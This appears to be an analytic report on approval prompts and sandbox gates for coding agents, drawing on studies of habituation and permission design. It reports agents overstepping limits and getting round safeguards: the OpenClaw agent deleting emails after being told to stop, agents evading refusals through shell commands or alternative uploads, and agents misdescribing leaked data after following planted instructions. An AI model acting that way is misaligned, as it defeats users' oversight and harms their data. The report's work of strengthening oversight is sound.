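Another argument for holding every action that leaves the sandbox is that no one has to know in advance which ones are irreversible or unrequested. The operating system can reliably detect that an action leaves the sandbox, but it can't detect either of those properties, so a developer or an automated reviewer has to judge them, often without the relevant facts. For example, the developer may not know that a workflow on her branch has the production password, and the reviewer may not know that the repository is public.

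NVIDIA acknowledges that people who answer prompts all day start approving them without looking, so it recommends making prompts rare. It says organizations should forbid some actions outright, allow free work inside the project, pre-approve a few specific operations and leave case-by-case approval for the rest. But pre-approval brings back much of the risk. Any team using GitHub will want to pre-approve github.com, which lets the push with the customers' addresses go through without a prompt and leaves the strict rule applying mainly to destinations that are rarely used.

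The argument for confirming only exceptions is that the developer's request may already authorize the action. If she has just written "fix this and open a pull request", she will say yes to a prompt about opening one, and her answer adds no information. Such prompts use up attention that she will need for the one action she would have refused. Anthropic's tests, which compared people's answers with its automated reviewer's, support the idea that frequent prompts make poor safeguards.

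OpenAI argues that someone other than the working agent should decide, because that agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. A separate reviewer considers only whether the action should run, given the user's intent and the likely impact.

Both companies have a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts, since agents that run for longer do more paid work. Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. The difference may partly reflect which developers chose to use it, and the extra pull requests are a benefit only if someone wanted them.

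The weakness of this position is that someone has to recognise the exceptions. If the reviewer misreads a request or mistakes a public repository for a private one, the rule fails without anyone noticing. Requiring confirmation for every action that leaves the sandbox at least ensures that a person sees it, even if she then approves it without checking carefully.

A check that Anthropic added to Claude Code in November 2026 shows how hard it is to decide which actions should wait for a person. Introduced on November 3, it asked for confirmation before a web or shell command sent the user's account email address over the network. Six days later, Anthropic narrowed the check to one kind of shell command, which Claude Code now refuses without asking. According to the changelog, other commands and scheduled runs no longer stop at the prompt. Developers' email addresses appear in many harmless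 commands, so a check that considered only the data, and not the destination or the request, flagged too many of them.

For routine work in a known repository, the case for confirming only exceptions is stronger. The developer asked for the work and can delete the branch, so the push doesn't merit a prompt, provided that something checks the content first and CI on the branch has no dangerous credentials. If CI does have such credentials, Copilot's approach of allowing the push but holding the workflow is better than asking about the push, because the developer is then asked at the point where the damage would occur. NVIDIA's position is better for a destination the agent has never used before. The developer's request doesn't cover that destination unless she named it, and these prompts should be rare enough for her to read.

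### Eleven actions and their treatment

The agent can take an action that fails a test if the developer asked for it and the harm is small. It should ask her when her answer could supply missing information, such as which branches she meant. It should refuse when her approval wouldn't make the action acceptable, either because the data belongs to other people or because the rule is meant to leave the decision to someone else. The table assumes that the developer asked the agent to fix the delivery-date bug and made no other request unless one is listed.

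| Action | Tests it fails | Treatment |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Push the fix to the agent's own branch in the private repository, where CI holds no important secrets | Starts CI, with little at stake | Proceed |
| Make the same push where CI can reach the live database | Starts CI with real credentials; affects customers | Ask, or push and hold CI |
| Open a pull request in the team's project after "fix this and open a pull request" | Sends notifications that nobody can recall | Proceed |
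| Push the fix straight to `main` | Affects colleagues; may start a release; not requested | Ask |
| Force-push a shared branch after "clean up the PR" | Hard to undo; affects colleagues; not specifically requested | Ask |
| Delete remote branches after "clean up old branches" | Hard to undo in bulk; affects colleagues; request unclear | Ask, with the list of branches |
| Open a pull request on the date library's public project | Strangers see it; hard to remove; gives maintainers work; not requested | Ask |
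| Post `/deploy` as a comment | Starts a release; affects customers; not requested | Ask |
| Publish a debugging log on a public code-sharing site | Anyone may see and copy it; may contain confidential data; not requested | Refuse |
| Push a commit that contains customers' addresses | Carries other people's data; copies may survive deletion; not requested | Refuse, even if the repository is private |
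| Merge the agent's own pull request before anyone has reviewed it | Affects colleagues; may start a release; bypasses the reviewer | Refuse |

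## What an approval prompt shows and what a yes covers

A rule that an agent must ask before it pushes to `main` leaves the decision to a person, but doesn't specify what information she gets. She sees a few lines of text, usually in the middle of other work, and her answer may apply to one push or to every push from then on.

### From the proposed action to the answer

The model writes a tool call, for example `git push origin delivery-date`, and the harness holds it while checking its rules. If no rule determines whether the call can run, the harness shows the developer a description of it and waits. If she agrees, the harness runs the command and passes the output to the model. If she refuses, the model receives a message saying so and continues, often with a different tool call.

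*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a proxy between the agent and an MCP server that forwards each call, blocks it or asks the user first. MCP's specification requires the application running the agent to get the user's consent before using any tool. But *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the protocol cannot enforce this, so the application determines whether posting a comment on an issue waits for approval.

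The harness also has to recognise an action before it can hold it for approval. For shell commands, most harnesses compare the text with a list of patterns. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) counted about 150 such built-in rules in Claude Code and 120 in Codex. A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting a file, misses a Python script that deletes the same file. A rule for `git push` misses `./release.sh` if the push is inside the script.

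### Why "confirm before acting" is not a gate

Telling an agent to ask first doesn't reliably replace an approval prompt, because the agent can lose the instruction during a long session. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced her account of what happened. The instruction had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness shortens a long session to fit what the model can take in, and the instruction was lost.

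The agent began deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" two minutes later, while the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and killed the processes. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a machine-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

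Yue's orders to wait and to stop were only text for the model to take into account, and nothing outside the model held the commands until she agreed. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on how the model interpreted her messages. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes the agent's later admission, "I violated it", but a model can write an apology without understanding what went wrong.

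Compaction is Yue's own diagnosis, but it fits a wider pattern. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 reports of damaged or leaked files, and in 56 of them the agent failed to follow an instruction. In 38 of the 56, the agent ignored an instruction that was still in its input, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the session (a few reports involve both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow one that was missing from its input.

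A gate on the mail program's commands would have held the deletions for approval even after the agent lost the instruction, but it would not necessarily have saved the emails. One command in the screenshot carried a comment about trashing everything older than February 15 that wasn't on a "keep list". If a prompt had shown Yue that command, she would still have needed to know what was on the list to judge whether to approve it.

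### What the person can judge

A developer reading an approval prompt has some information that the harness lacks, above all what she asked for and why. She can tell that a push fits the task, or that a request to read her email doesn't, but she is much less likely to know what the command will do.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues studied how software practitioners handle approval prompts. They interviewed 18 people who use coding agents, then surveyed 115 others to see whether the same patterns turned up more widely. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully. A third said they skim, about a third check which file the request names, a quarter look mainly at the command or title, and a fifth approve by default. (Respondents could choose several answers.) Most said they look harder at requests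 to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and at unexpected requests.

Relying on the type of action and on surprise is a sensible way to save effort, but it works badly for a push in the middle of a coding task, because the developer expects a push and the command looks the same with or without the customer file. The survey also relies on self-reports, and the researchers recruited participants through professional contacts and social media, so the sample may lean towards people with strong views on permissions. People who say they read carefully may still miss a good deal. According to the blog Hyrax, Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into their prompts, whereas users reject 39% of the plans agents propose.

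Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of cases where something had gone wrong. The reports date from between February 2024 and March 2026 and come mostly from GitHub issues. The team labelled 100 by cause by hand, then had an agent label the full set and reviewed its work. User review was a contributing cause in 105 reports. The team coded 80 of these as auto-approved, because the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 as uninformative approval, because the prompt didn't show what the command would do. These add up to 111, so six reports must have both labels.

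These counts are weak evidence that people answer prompts carelessly, because in the larger group the users had typically switched prompts off. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session. The 31 reports are better evidence about the wording of prompts, but they make up only about a tenth of the collection. None of the figures is a rate, because people publish disasters and not the thousands of approvals that went fine. The researchers also built a filesystem meant to replace most such prompts, so they had a reason to look for prompts that fail.

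The researchers' examples are still convincing. `python3 setup.py` and `npm test` look routine no matter what the scripts they run contain. Long commands can be just as hard to read. When asked to replace one word in a file, Codex wrote a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched for the result. The longest command Codex produced in the tests was 330 characters long.

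Zhong and colleagues also built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command, such as one that formats code or cleans up old builds, secretly deleted or overwrote files. Claude Code caused this damage in 10 of them. Codex asked the user in all 11 because its sandbox had blocked the command, but its prompt showed the command and the task, not the files at risk. A user who wanted her code formatted would have had no reason to refuse, and the researchers didn't count these prompts as preventing the harm.

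### One push, two prompts

Suppose the agent has finished the delivery-date fix and is about to push two commits, one of which contains the customers' addresses. Here is a prompt that shows only the command:

```
The agent wants to run:

    git push origin delivery-date

[Allow]   [Allow and don't ask again]   [Refuse]
```

And here is one that describes the same push by its effects:

```
Push 2 commits to GitHub

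CHECK       test/customers.csv is new: 4,812 rows,
            with names and street addresses

An approval prompt for a git push might show that the agent wants to push two commits to a new branch, `delivery-date`, in `github.com/webshop/storefront`, a private repository visible to 38 people. It would list the commits as `a41c9e2` ("Fix delivery date across time zones") and `7be03d1` ("Add test data"). It would also show that they add 6 lines to `src/delivery/date.js` and remove 2, and add 4,812 lines to `test/customers.csv`. Finally, it would include the undo instructions, which are to delete the branch, and a warning that anyone who has already fetched it keeps a copy.

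[Allow these 2 commits]   [Refuse]   [Refuse and explain]
```

The bare prompt asks the developer whether she wants a push, and she does. The detailed one gives her a reason to refuse.

The harness can work out most of the detailed prompt without a model. Git can report the address behind `origin` and list the commits and files that the server doesn't yet have, and GitHub can report whether the repository is private. Only the warning about street addresses needs a content scan. The harness should gather these facts itself instead of asking the agent for a summary. An agent that has followed planted instructions could describe the address file as test data, as the commit message in the example does, and even an honest agent may believe that it is. Yan raises a similar problem with MCP, where tool makers describe their own tools and no central authority checks the descriptions.

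The approval also has to cover only what the developer saw. If the agent adds a third commit while she is reading, a yes to "push this branch" would push that commit too. The harness can avoid this by pushing the commit with the hash shown in the prompt, instead of whatever the branch contains when she clicks.

More detail takes longer to read. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 42% said they sometimes reduce or skip their reading of an agent's reasoning because they are tired, short of time or overloaded with information. Users will sometimes skim or skip a ten-line prompt too if they see one for every push, so the example puts the unusual file at the top. Two lines would be enough for a push that contains only the date function.

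The line on undoing comes from a proposal by Salerno and colleagues that prompts show whether and how an action can be rolled back, with stronger warnings where it can't. They based this on interviews in which people considered the type of action, what could go wrong and whether they could undo it. One interviewee was wary of deletions but relied on git and backups to make mistakes recoverable. Zhong and colleagues' reports support the idea because the damage varied so much. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to repair, 29% took substantial effort and 40% involved losses that nobody could recover. But an undo line can reassure people too much. For the push above, a line that said only "Delete the branch" would be true but would mislead the developer about the addresses.

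### Once, for the session, or always

A yes can cover one action, similar actions until the session ends, or similar actions in every later session. It is hard to decide which actions count as similar. When Codex requested approval for its long command for replacing a word, the prompt also offered an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. That option would have approved such edits to any file. Approving only the exact command for future use would have been too narrow, because the agent will probably never write it again.

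MCP tools often give users a cruder choice. Li and colleagues describe a user who permanently allows a file-search tool so that the agent can find a price list in the sales folder. The agent can later search her entire home directory, because the permission is tied to the tool's name and not to the folder. If she permanently allows an email tool, the agent can send any attachment to anyone.

Commercial products differ a good deal in which permissions they let users set in advance. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action under a permission policy, and they found no way to give it in advance. In ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, they couldn't set any browser permissions.

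A developer who approves an action for a whole session also approves it in circumstances she hasn't seen. NVIDIA's January 2026 guidance recommends, but does not mandate, a separate approval for each action that breaks the sandbox's isolation, which would avoid this problem. Under the guidance, an agent should not take some actions even with approval. For example, if an agent's configuration file needs changing, the user should edit it herself.

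The more often the agent leaves the sandbox, the more prompts the developer has to answer under this rule. If the agent fetches ten times and pushes five times in an afternoon while trying to get CI to pass, the developer answers 15 prompts instead of one.

A test by Zhong and colleagues gives some idea of how many prompts an agent avoids by asking only at the sandbox boundary. They gave several agents 112 simple file tasks and had a program answer the prompts, choosing "don't ask again" wherever it could. Codex, which asked only when a command had to leave its sandbox, averaged 0.4 prompts per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code, 1.3 for Copilot and 2.2 for Gemini. Codex didn't ask at all for work inside the project. NVIDIA's rule looks practical for an agent that mostly stays in its project, but much less so for one that pushes every few minutes.

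Li and colleagues propose approvals with clearer limits. Their system, ConLeash, offers choices such as "this file" or "this folder", and for an email it ties the attachment to the recipient. Calls within the chosen limits run without a prompt, and a call that goes beyond them triggers a new one. For the bug fix, the user could allow pushes to the `delivery-date` branch that change only files under `src/`. Fourteen routine pushes would then run without a prompt, and the one with `test/customers.csv` would trigger one. An agent under an attacker's influence could still paste the addresses into a source file, so the content would still need checking.

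Some designs try to infer the right scope from what a user has approved before. Yan suggests that after repeated approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient for the user to confirm. Salerno and colleagues are more sceptical of relying on past approvals. A third of their respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and one interviewee described approving them without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". Twenty approvals in a row may therefore reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than a considered wish to stop being asked. Asking the user to confirm a rule, as Yan suggests, helps only if the user reads that request more carefully than the earlier ones.

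### What a refusal covers

If the developer refuses the push that includes the addresses, the agent still has to deliver the fix. It might remove the file and try again, which is what she wants. It might also upload the same files through GitHub's API, or put them on a public code-sharing site, as agents in earlier cases tried to do when an approved route failed. Her refusal applied only to the one push command, so it doesn't cover these uploads.

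A developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex while debugging, after which the agent stopped asking but continued to work. The developer felt that it had found a way around the refusals and couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected them. The researchers don't treat every such workaround as misconduct, since finding another way is often useful. They argue that users need to be able to say whether a refusal covers one action, leaving room for another solution ("You may not read my password file"), or a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

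A button for the broader refusal would be easy to add, but the harness would then have to enforce it. If the harness only passes the refusal to the model as text, the user is again relying on the model to follow an instruction. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, the shell provided a way around limits on an agent's built-in tools. For example, an agent could use the command `cat` to read a file that the Read tool wasn't allowed to open. Their filesystem, YoloFS, attaches the refusal to the file instead, so it applies whichever command the agent tries. For a push, the closest equivalent is to withhold the credential or block the destination, which is effective but also stops the harmless commits from being pushed.

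### Which improvements have evidence behind them

ConLeash has the most direct evidence. On a benchmark built by Li and colleagues, it let through 98.3% of harmless calls without a prompt and caught 99.4% of those that exceeded the user's permission. In 50 real agent sessions, it detected 278 of the 291 calls that exceeded permission. Sixteen people also used it alongside ordinary tool-wide prompts. They chose its limited "always" permissions 3.5 times as often as unlimited ones, and 15 preferred ConLeash. This is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions when a prompt offers them, but it doesn't show that they refuse more harmful actions.

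Prompts that ask about affected files instead of commands have been tested technically, but no person answered a prompt in any of the tests. In the 112 file tasks, YoloFS paired with Claude Code needed 0.4 prompts per task, less than half as many as Claude Code alone. YoloFS also holds back file changes until the user accepts them. This kept the original files safe in all 11 projects with hidden damage, and in eight of them the agent noticed the damage and reversed it on its own. The method works only for files on the developer's machine, since a filesystem cannot undo a push.

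In one condition of Yan's study, 34 participants without software backgrounds approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant, using plain-language prompts that spelled out the data, recipient or amount. They still approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. Some of these were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 allowed. Without that item, the rate falls to about 32%. The result shows that people may understand a request and still approve something they never asked for. Yan didn't vary the wording and nothing real was at stake, so the study can't establish whether plain descriptions work better than technical ones.

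Showing whether an action can be undone and letting a refusal cover a whole approach are still proposals, based on what practitioners said they wanted. Yan's idea of a short countdown in which the user can cancel a reversible action is also still a proposal. None of these studies compared anything like the two push prompts above. A simple experiment could give developers the same coding task, show half of them the bare command and half the detailed version, include a customer file in one of the pushes, and count how many developers in each group refuse that push.

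## What repeated approval prompts do to attention

A detailed push prompt helps only if the developer reads it. On a busy afternoon, she may click Allow within a second, whether the prompt mentions the customers' addresses or shows only the command. Her quick approval could have at least four causes, and only some depend on how many prompts she has already answered.

### Four reasons for a quick yes

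Habituation means responding less to something that keeps recurring without consequence. A developer barely looks at the fortieth approval prompt because it resembles the previous 39. This can happen even when she isn't tired, and she may not notice it.

Every approval prompt makes the reviewer stop her own work, figure out what the agent wants and decide. That effort tires her, and after enough prompts she decides with less care. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), a paper on when agents should ask for approval, describes a reviewer who has reached the three-hundredth routine approval and is "primed to keep clicking" the approve button.

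If almost everything the agent asks for is harmless, the developer expects the next request to be harmless too and doesn't search it for a reason to refuse. This can happen even with the first prompt of the day.

Her trust may also be justified. If she has watched the agent push to its own low-risk branch for weeks, she gains little by studying another push. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' decisions depend partly on how well they know the agent and on the environment it runs in, and both can be good reasons to approve quickly.

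Nobody can tell these cases apart by counting approvals, because the click looks the same in all of them. The developer's catch rate, the share of dangerous actions she refuses, should change differently in each case.

| Explanation | Why she says yes quickly | What should happen to her catch rate |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Habituation | The prompt looks familiar | Falls with repetition; recovers partly after a break or when the prompt looks different |
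| Fatigue | Judging each request takes effort | Falls over a long session, even for prompts that look new; recovers with rest |
| Rarity | She doesn't expect danger | Low from the start; rises if danger is common or someone warns her |
| Justified trust | She knows that this kind of action is safe | Stays high for dangerous or unfamiliar actions |

Several of these can affect the same person in the same hour. To find out whether quick approvals are a problem, researchers have to show people requests they should refuse.

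### Brain scans and a fake app store

The idea that repeated prompts lose their effect comes from research on computer security warnings, such as a browser's message that a website may be unsafe. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reviewed about a decade of this work and found that most studies had inferred this habituation without measuring it. In one of them, a 2012 laboratory study by Krol and colleagues, 81% of participants ignored a download warning. Of those, 56% later blamed their daily exposure to warnings, but people don't always know why they ignored something.

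In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues measured habituation more directly with fMRI scans, which track activity in different parts of the brain. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less for polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance between showings.

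The 2018 study, by an overlapping team, followed people for longer. Fifteen participants lay in a scanner on five consecutive days and looked at 260 images a day, 160 of them security warnings, while a device tracked their eyes. Half of the warnings always looked the same, and the other half varied, for example with a red background or a short animation. On average, participants' eyes paused on a warning about nine times on the first day and just over seven times on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to cancel the decline. Vance and colleagues also mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day. Tired participants would have responded less to those too, so the comparison helped the researchers separate habituation from fatigue.

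Someone can glance at a warning and still obey it, so the researchers also ran a field experiment. For three weeks, 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own Android phones, using an app store the researchers had built and pretended not to run. Before each download, a screen listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that asked to charge purchases to their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these permissions before starting.

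At first, students rejected 87% of the forbidden apps, but after three weeks they rejected only 64%. The rate fell to 55% among students whose permission screen always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose screen kept changing its appearance.

The gap between 55% and 76% is the most convincing result, because the researchers randomly assigned students to the two versions, which differed only in appearance. The overall decline is harder to interpret. Some students may have grown bored with a daily chore. Students who installed a forbidden app presumably noticed no harm from it, since the researchers had checked that the apps were safe, and may have concluded that the instructions exaggerated the danger.

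The students became less careful even though they saw fewer than five permission screens a day on average. The listed permissions varied from app to app, even in the version whose look never changed. Approval prompts for agents also keep the same box and buttons while the command changes. But the students had a much easier job than a developer has, because they knew exactly what to refuse and more than a third of the screens they saw listed something forbidden.

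### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic tested attention to an agent's approval prompts more directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It published the results in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default on most of its plans. Anthropic had hired the testers through a research vendor for what it called a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous.

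Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the dangerous command and the rest approved it. Auto mode's reviewing model blocked 89% of the same commands. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts.

Either habituation or fatigue would produce the drop from 17% to 5%. The experiment can't distinguish between them because it had no equivalent of the new pictures in the brain-scanning study. Some of the drop may also come from differences between testers. Those who click quickly get through more prompts, so the group that reached a fiftieth prompt may have contained more people who were careless from the beginning. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the position of the dangerous prompt.

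Repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure, though. About 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command early still approved it. If all 1,053 testers had done as well as that group, about 179 would have refused the command, compared with the 143 who did. These figures suggest that a company would still miss more than 80% of dangerous commands even if it kept its developers as fresh as they were in the first few minutes.

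Habituation could still account for some of the early misses, although the length of the session can't. The testers may already have seen some prompts by then, since Anthropic doesn't say how many came first, and in the brain scans people's response fell after a single repetition. Testers may also have brought the habit from years of dismissing dialog boxes.

Some testers may simply not have understood the command. Anthropic calls the commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them, and a danger that is obvious to a security engineer may not be obvious to everyone in a paid study. The announcement calls the participants professional testers in its text but developers in a chart that Willison reproduced. The prompt may not have helped either, because most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human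 Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission designs. The more informative displays, such as a view of the changed lines, accompany file edits.

Others may have understood it and not cared. The code wasn't theirs, the environment existed only for the study, and they might reasonably have assumed that the organisers wouldn't let them destroy anything important. A developer has a better reason to stop a command that would delete her own work. But the testers knew that someone was watching them, which usually makes people more careful, and they didn't have a developer's deadlines. It's hard to say whether a developer's catch rate would be higher or lower than 13.6%.

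The experiment also didn't measure outward-facing actions separately. A push that leaks the customers' addresses looks more ordinary than a command that wipes a disk, so people might well miss it more often than the commands in the test. Finally, Anthropic designed and published the comparison and sells the product that did better, which is a reason to want an independent repetition before anyone relies on the exact figures. It is a weaker reason to doubt that most testers missed the command, because a modest bias in the design wouldn't turn a good catch rate into 13.6%.

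### A game in which danger was common

If people miss dangerous commands because they don't expect any, they should do better when they know many are coming. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (scalex.dev, 2026) reports results from a browser game that comes close to testing this, in which players approve or deny an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands are threats, and the game warns players about them in advance. Over more than 40,000 runs and 409,000 decisions, the average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

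This is nearly five times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, as the rarity explanation predicts. But rarity isn't the only difference. The players chose to play, many of them after reading about the game on a forum for programmers, and they wanted a good score. Some of their success also came from being suspicious of commands in general. They blocked a harmless command that sets the address of an internal package server 59% of the time, and one that clears old build files 45% of the time. A developer who refused that much routine work would soon give up on the agent. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

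Even players who were looking for threats missed some kinds much more often than others. They missed 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, 33.4% in the category that covers sending data to unknown servers and installing packages with misleading names, and 35% of the commands that opened files outside the task, such as stored cloud credentials. The most effective trap was `npm run analyze`, which players approved 64.7% of the time. The log above the prompt showed that the script would send its output to an outside address, but most players either didn't read the log or didn't understand what it meant.

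Rarity and long sessions don't explain that result, because danger was common and the games were short. The players saw an innocent-looking command, with the evidence against it a few lines higher up. Someone approving a push that includes the wrong file is in the same position. The game is not a controlled study, as its designer acknowledges, but it suggests that people who are alert and expect trouble still miss leaks more often than they miss destructive actions.

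### Why 97% approval doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic also reports that, in real use, Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts and 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. It takes the 97% approval rate for permission prompts as a sign that many users click through reflexively, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

An approval rate is weak evidence of whether someone reads the prompts. Suppose a developer answers 500 prompts in a week and one of them would leak the customer file. If she reads every prompt carefully and refuses only the leak, she approves 99.8% of them. If she approves everything without reading, her rate is almost the same, 100%, but the file leaks. At the average rate of 97%, she would refuse 15 prompts, probably most of them because the agent had misunderstood the task or chosen a clumsy method, and you couldn't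 tell from the rate whether the leak was one of the 15.

Dangerous requests are probably rare, although nobody has a good count. The closest figure comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Somebody wanted most of the irreversible actions, so the share that should be refused may be smaller still. The figure is only a rough guide, because a model made the judgements and the agents did many kinds of work besides coding.

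The comparison with plans is only suggestive, because people judge plans and commands differently. A plan is a draft, and a user may dislike its approach, scope or order. Rejecting it is the normal way to ask for a better one and takes about a minute. A command is usually a small step in a plan the user has already accepted. If users reject the bad plans, fewer of the commands that follow will deserve a refusal, so careful users could produce both numbers. The 39% does show that users don't approve everything the agent proposes, and that they engage more when they have something substantial to judge.

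In the experiment, testers refused about 5% of clearly dangerous commands after 50 prompts, while ordinary users refuse 3% of all commands. If the two groups behave alike, which nobody has established, people late in a session refuse dangerous commands hardly more often than routine ones, and their answers would contain almost no information about which commands are dangerous. The difference between these two refusal rates in the same people would be a better measure than the approval rate.

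### Users who switch the prompts off

Many users have stopped answering prompts for whole classes of commands by setting allow-rules, which let matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one allow-rule for shell commands by hand. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

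The rules are often very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter, a program that runs other programs' code. (It doesn't make clear whether these percentages include users who wrote no rules.) For example, `Bash(python:*)` permits any command that begins with `python`. A developer might write this rule to avoid repeatedly approving the same test script. But a Python program can also push a branch, post a comment or upload a file, so the rule lets the agent do those things without asking her, unless the sandbox or another check blocks them.

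A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses all permission checks. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, although that figure includes people who clicked only once, perhaps for a trivial command.

Some of this is surely evidence of fatigue, as Zhong and colleagues concluded about automatic approval in their reports. Anthropic says Gusto adopted auto mode because the prompts were driving its engineers to bypass the checks. But a developer who runs the agent in a disposable virtual machine with no credentials risks little by turning the prompts off, and her sessions count towards the 25% too. Anthropic doesn't report how many of these sessions ran on a machine with access to anything important.

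These settings also change what the 97% approval rate means. The rate covers only the requests that people still answer, and many of the users with the least patience for prompts run sessions without them.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user who no longer approves each action may still be watching. In the February study of autonomy, Anthropic looked at how people's use of Claude Code changed as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By the time they had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

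Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and fits the idea of justified trust, since people have fewer reasons to correct a better agent. Within the company, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled.

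The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations, some of which Anthropic lists. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, which is partly why beginners used that method. The most experienced users may also have differed from casual users even in their first week. The data cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day.

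Most of the interruptions seem to be about the quality of the work. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Anthropic's list of common reasons doesn't include an agent being about to do something dangerous. That may only mean that danger is rare, but it's unclear how well people would notice it.

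Watching the agent also protects the developer's local files much better than it protects other people. She can interrupt a bad edit and restore the file, but a push has usually finished before she reads about it in the output. A higher interruption rate is therefore little reassurance for outward-facing actions, and the study doesn't report interruptions of those actions separately.

### Careful with code, less careful with actions

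Developers also report approving agent actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they do this for seven types of action. 64% said they often do so for at least one type. By type, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet, external services and connected tools.

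The last category is the closest to outward-facing actions, but it is broader. It includes looking up documentation as well as posting a comment in the team's issue tracker, and most developers would be right to pay less attention to lookups. The respondents may have had mainly harmless lookups in mind. Wu and colleagues treat approval without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, because it can be reasonable for familiar or low-risk actions.

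Developers who review code carefully are hardly more careful when approving an agent's actions. Among those who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that approving an action is a different task from reviewing code, which already exists and can be checked again later. To answer a prompt, a developer has to interrupt other work and predict what a command will do, and the command's effects may never appear in the code.

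Developers who knew about the dangers didn't review actions more closely either. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more freely, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The odds of often approving without close review were still about 2.8 times as high among the aware developers, although the plausible range was 1.3 to 5.8.

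The survey doesn't show that learning about accidents makes people careless, because it asked about everything at one time and the order of events is unknown. A developer who approves requests freely is more likely to see something go wrong with her own agent, and she would then count as aware of an incident. Wu and colleagues raise another possibility, that people who know the risks have moved their attention from approving to watching. In the survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But only 34% gave a risky or destructive command as a reason for intervening, while 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task. These reasons match those in Anthropic's data.

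Developers who gave their agents more freedom tended to scrutinize the remaining approval requests less, and the researchers found no link between that freedom and the use of other safeguards that might compensate for it. The 65 respondents who work on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone or stop an operation, also reported more approval without close review than the other respondents for six of the seven types of action. Only 20% of all respondents kept or checked a log of what their agents had done, which means many respondents would have trouble finding out later what they had approved.

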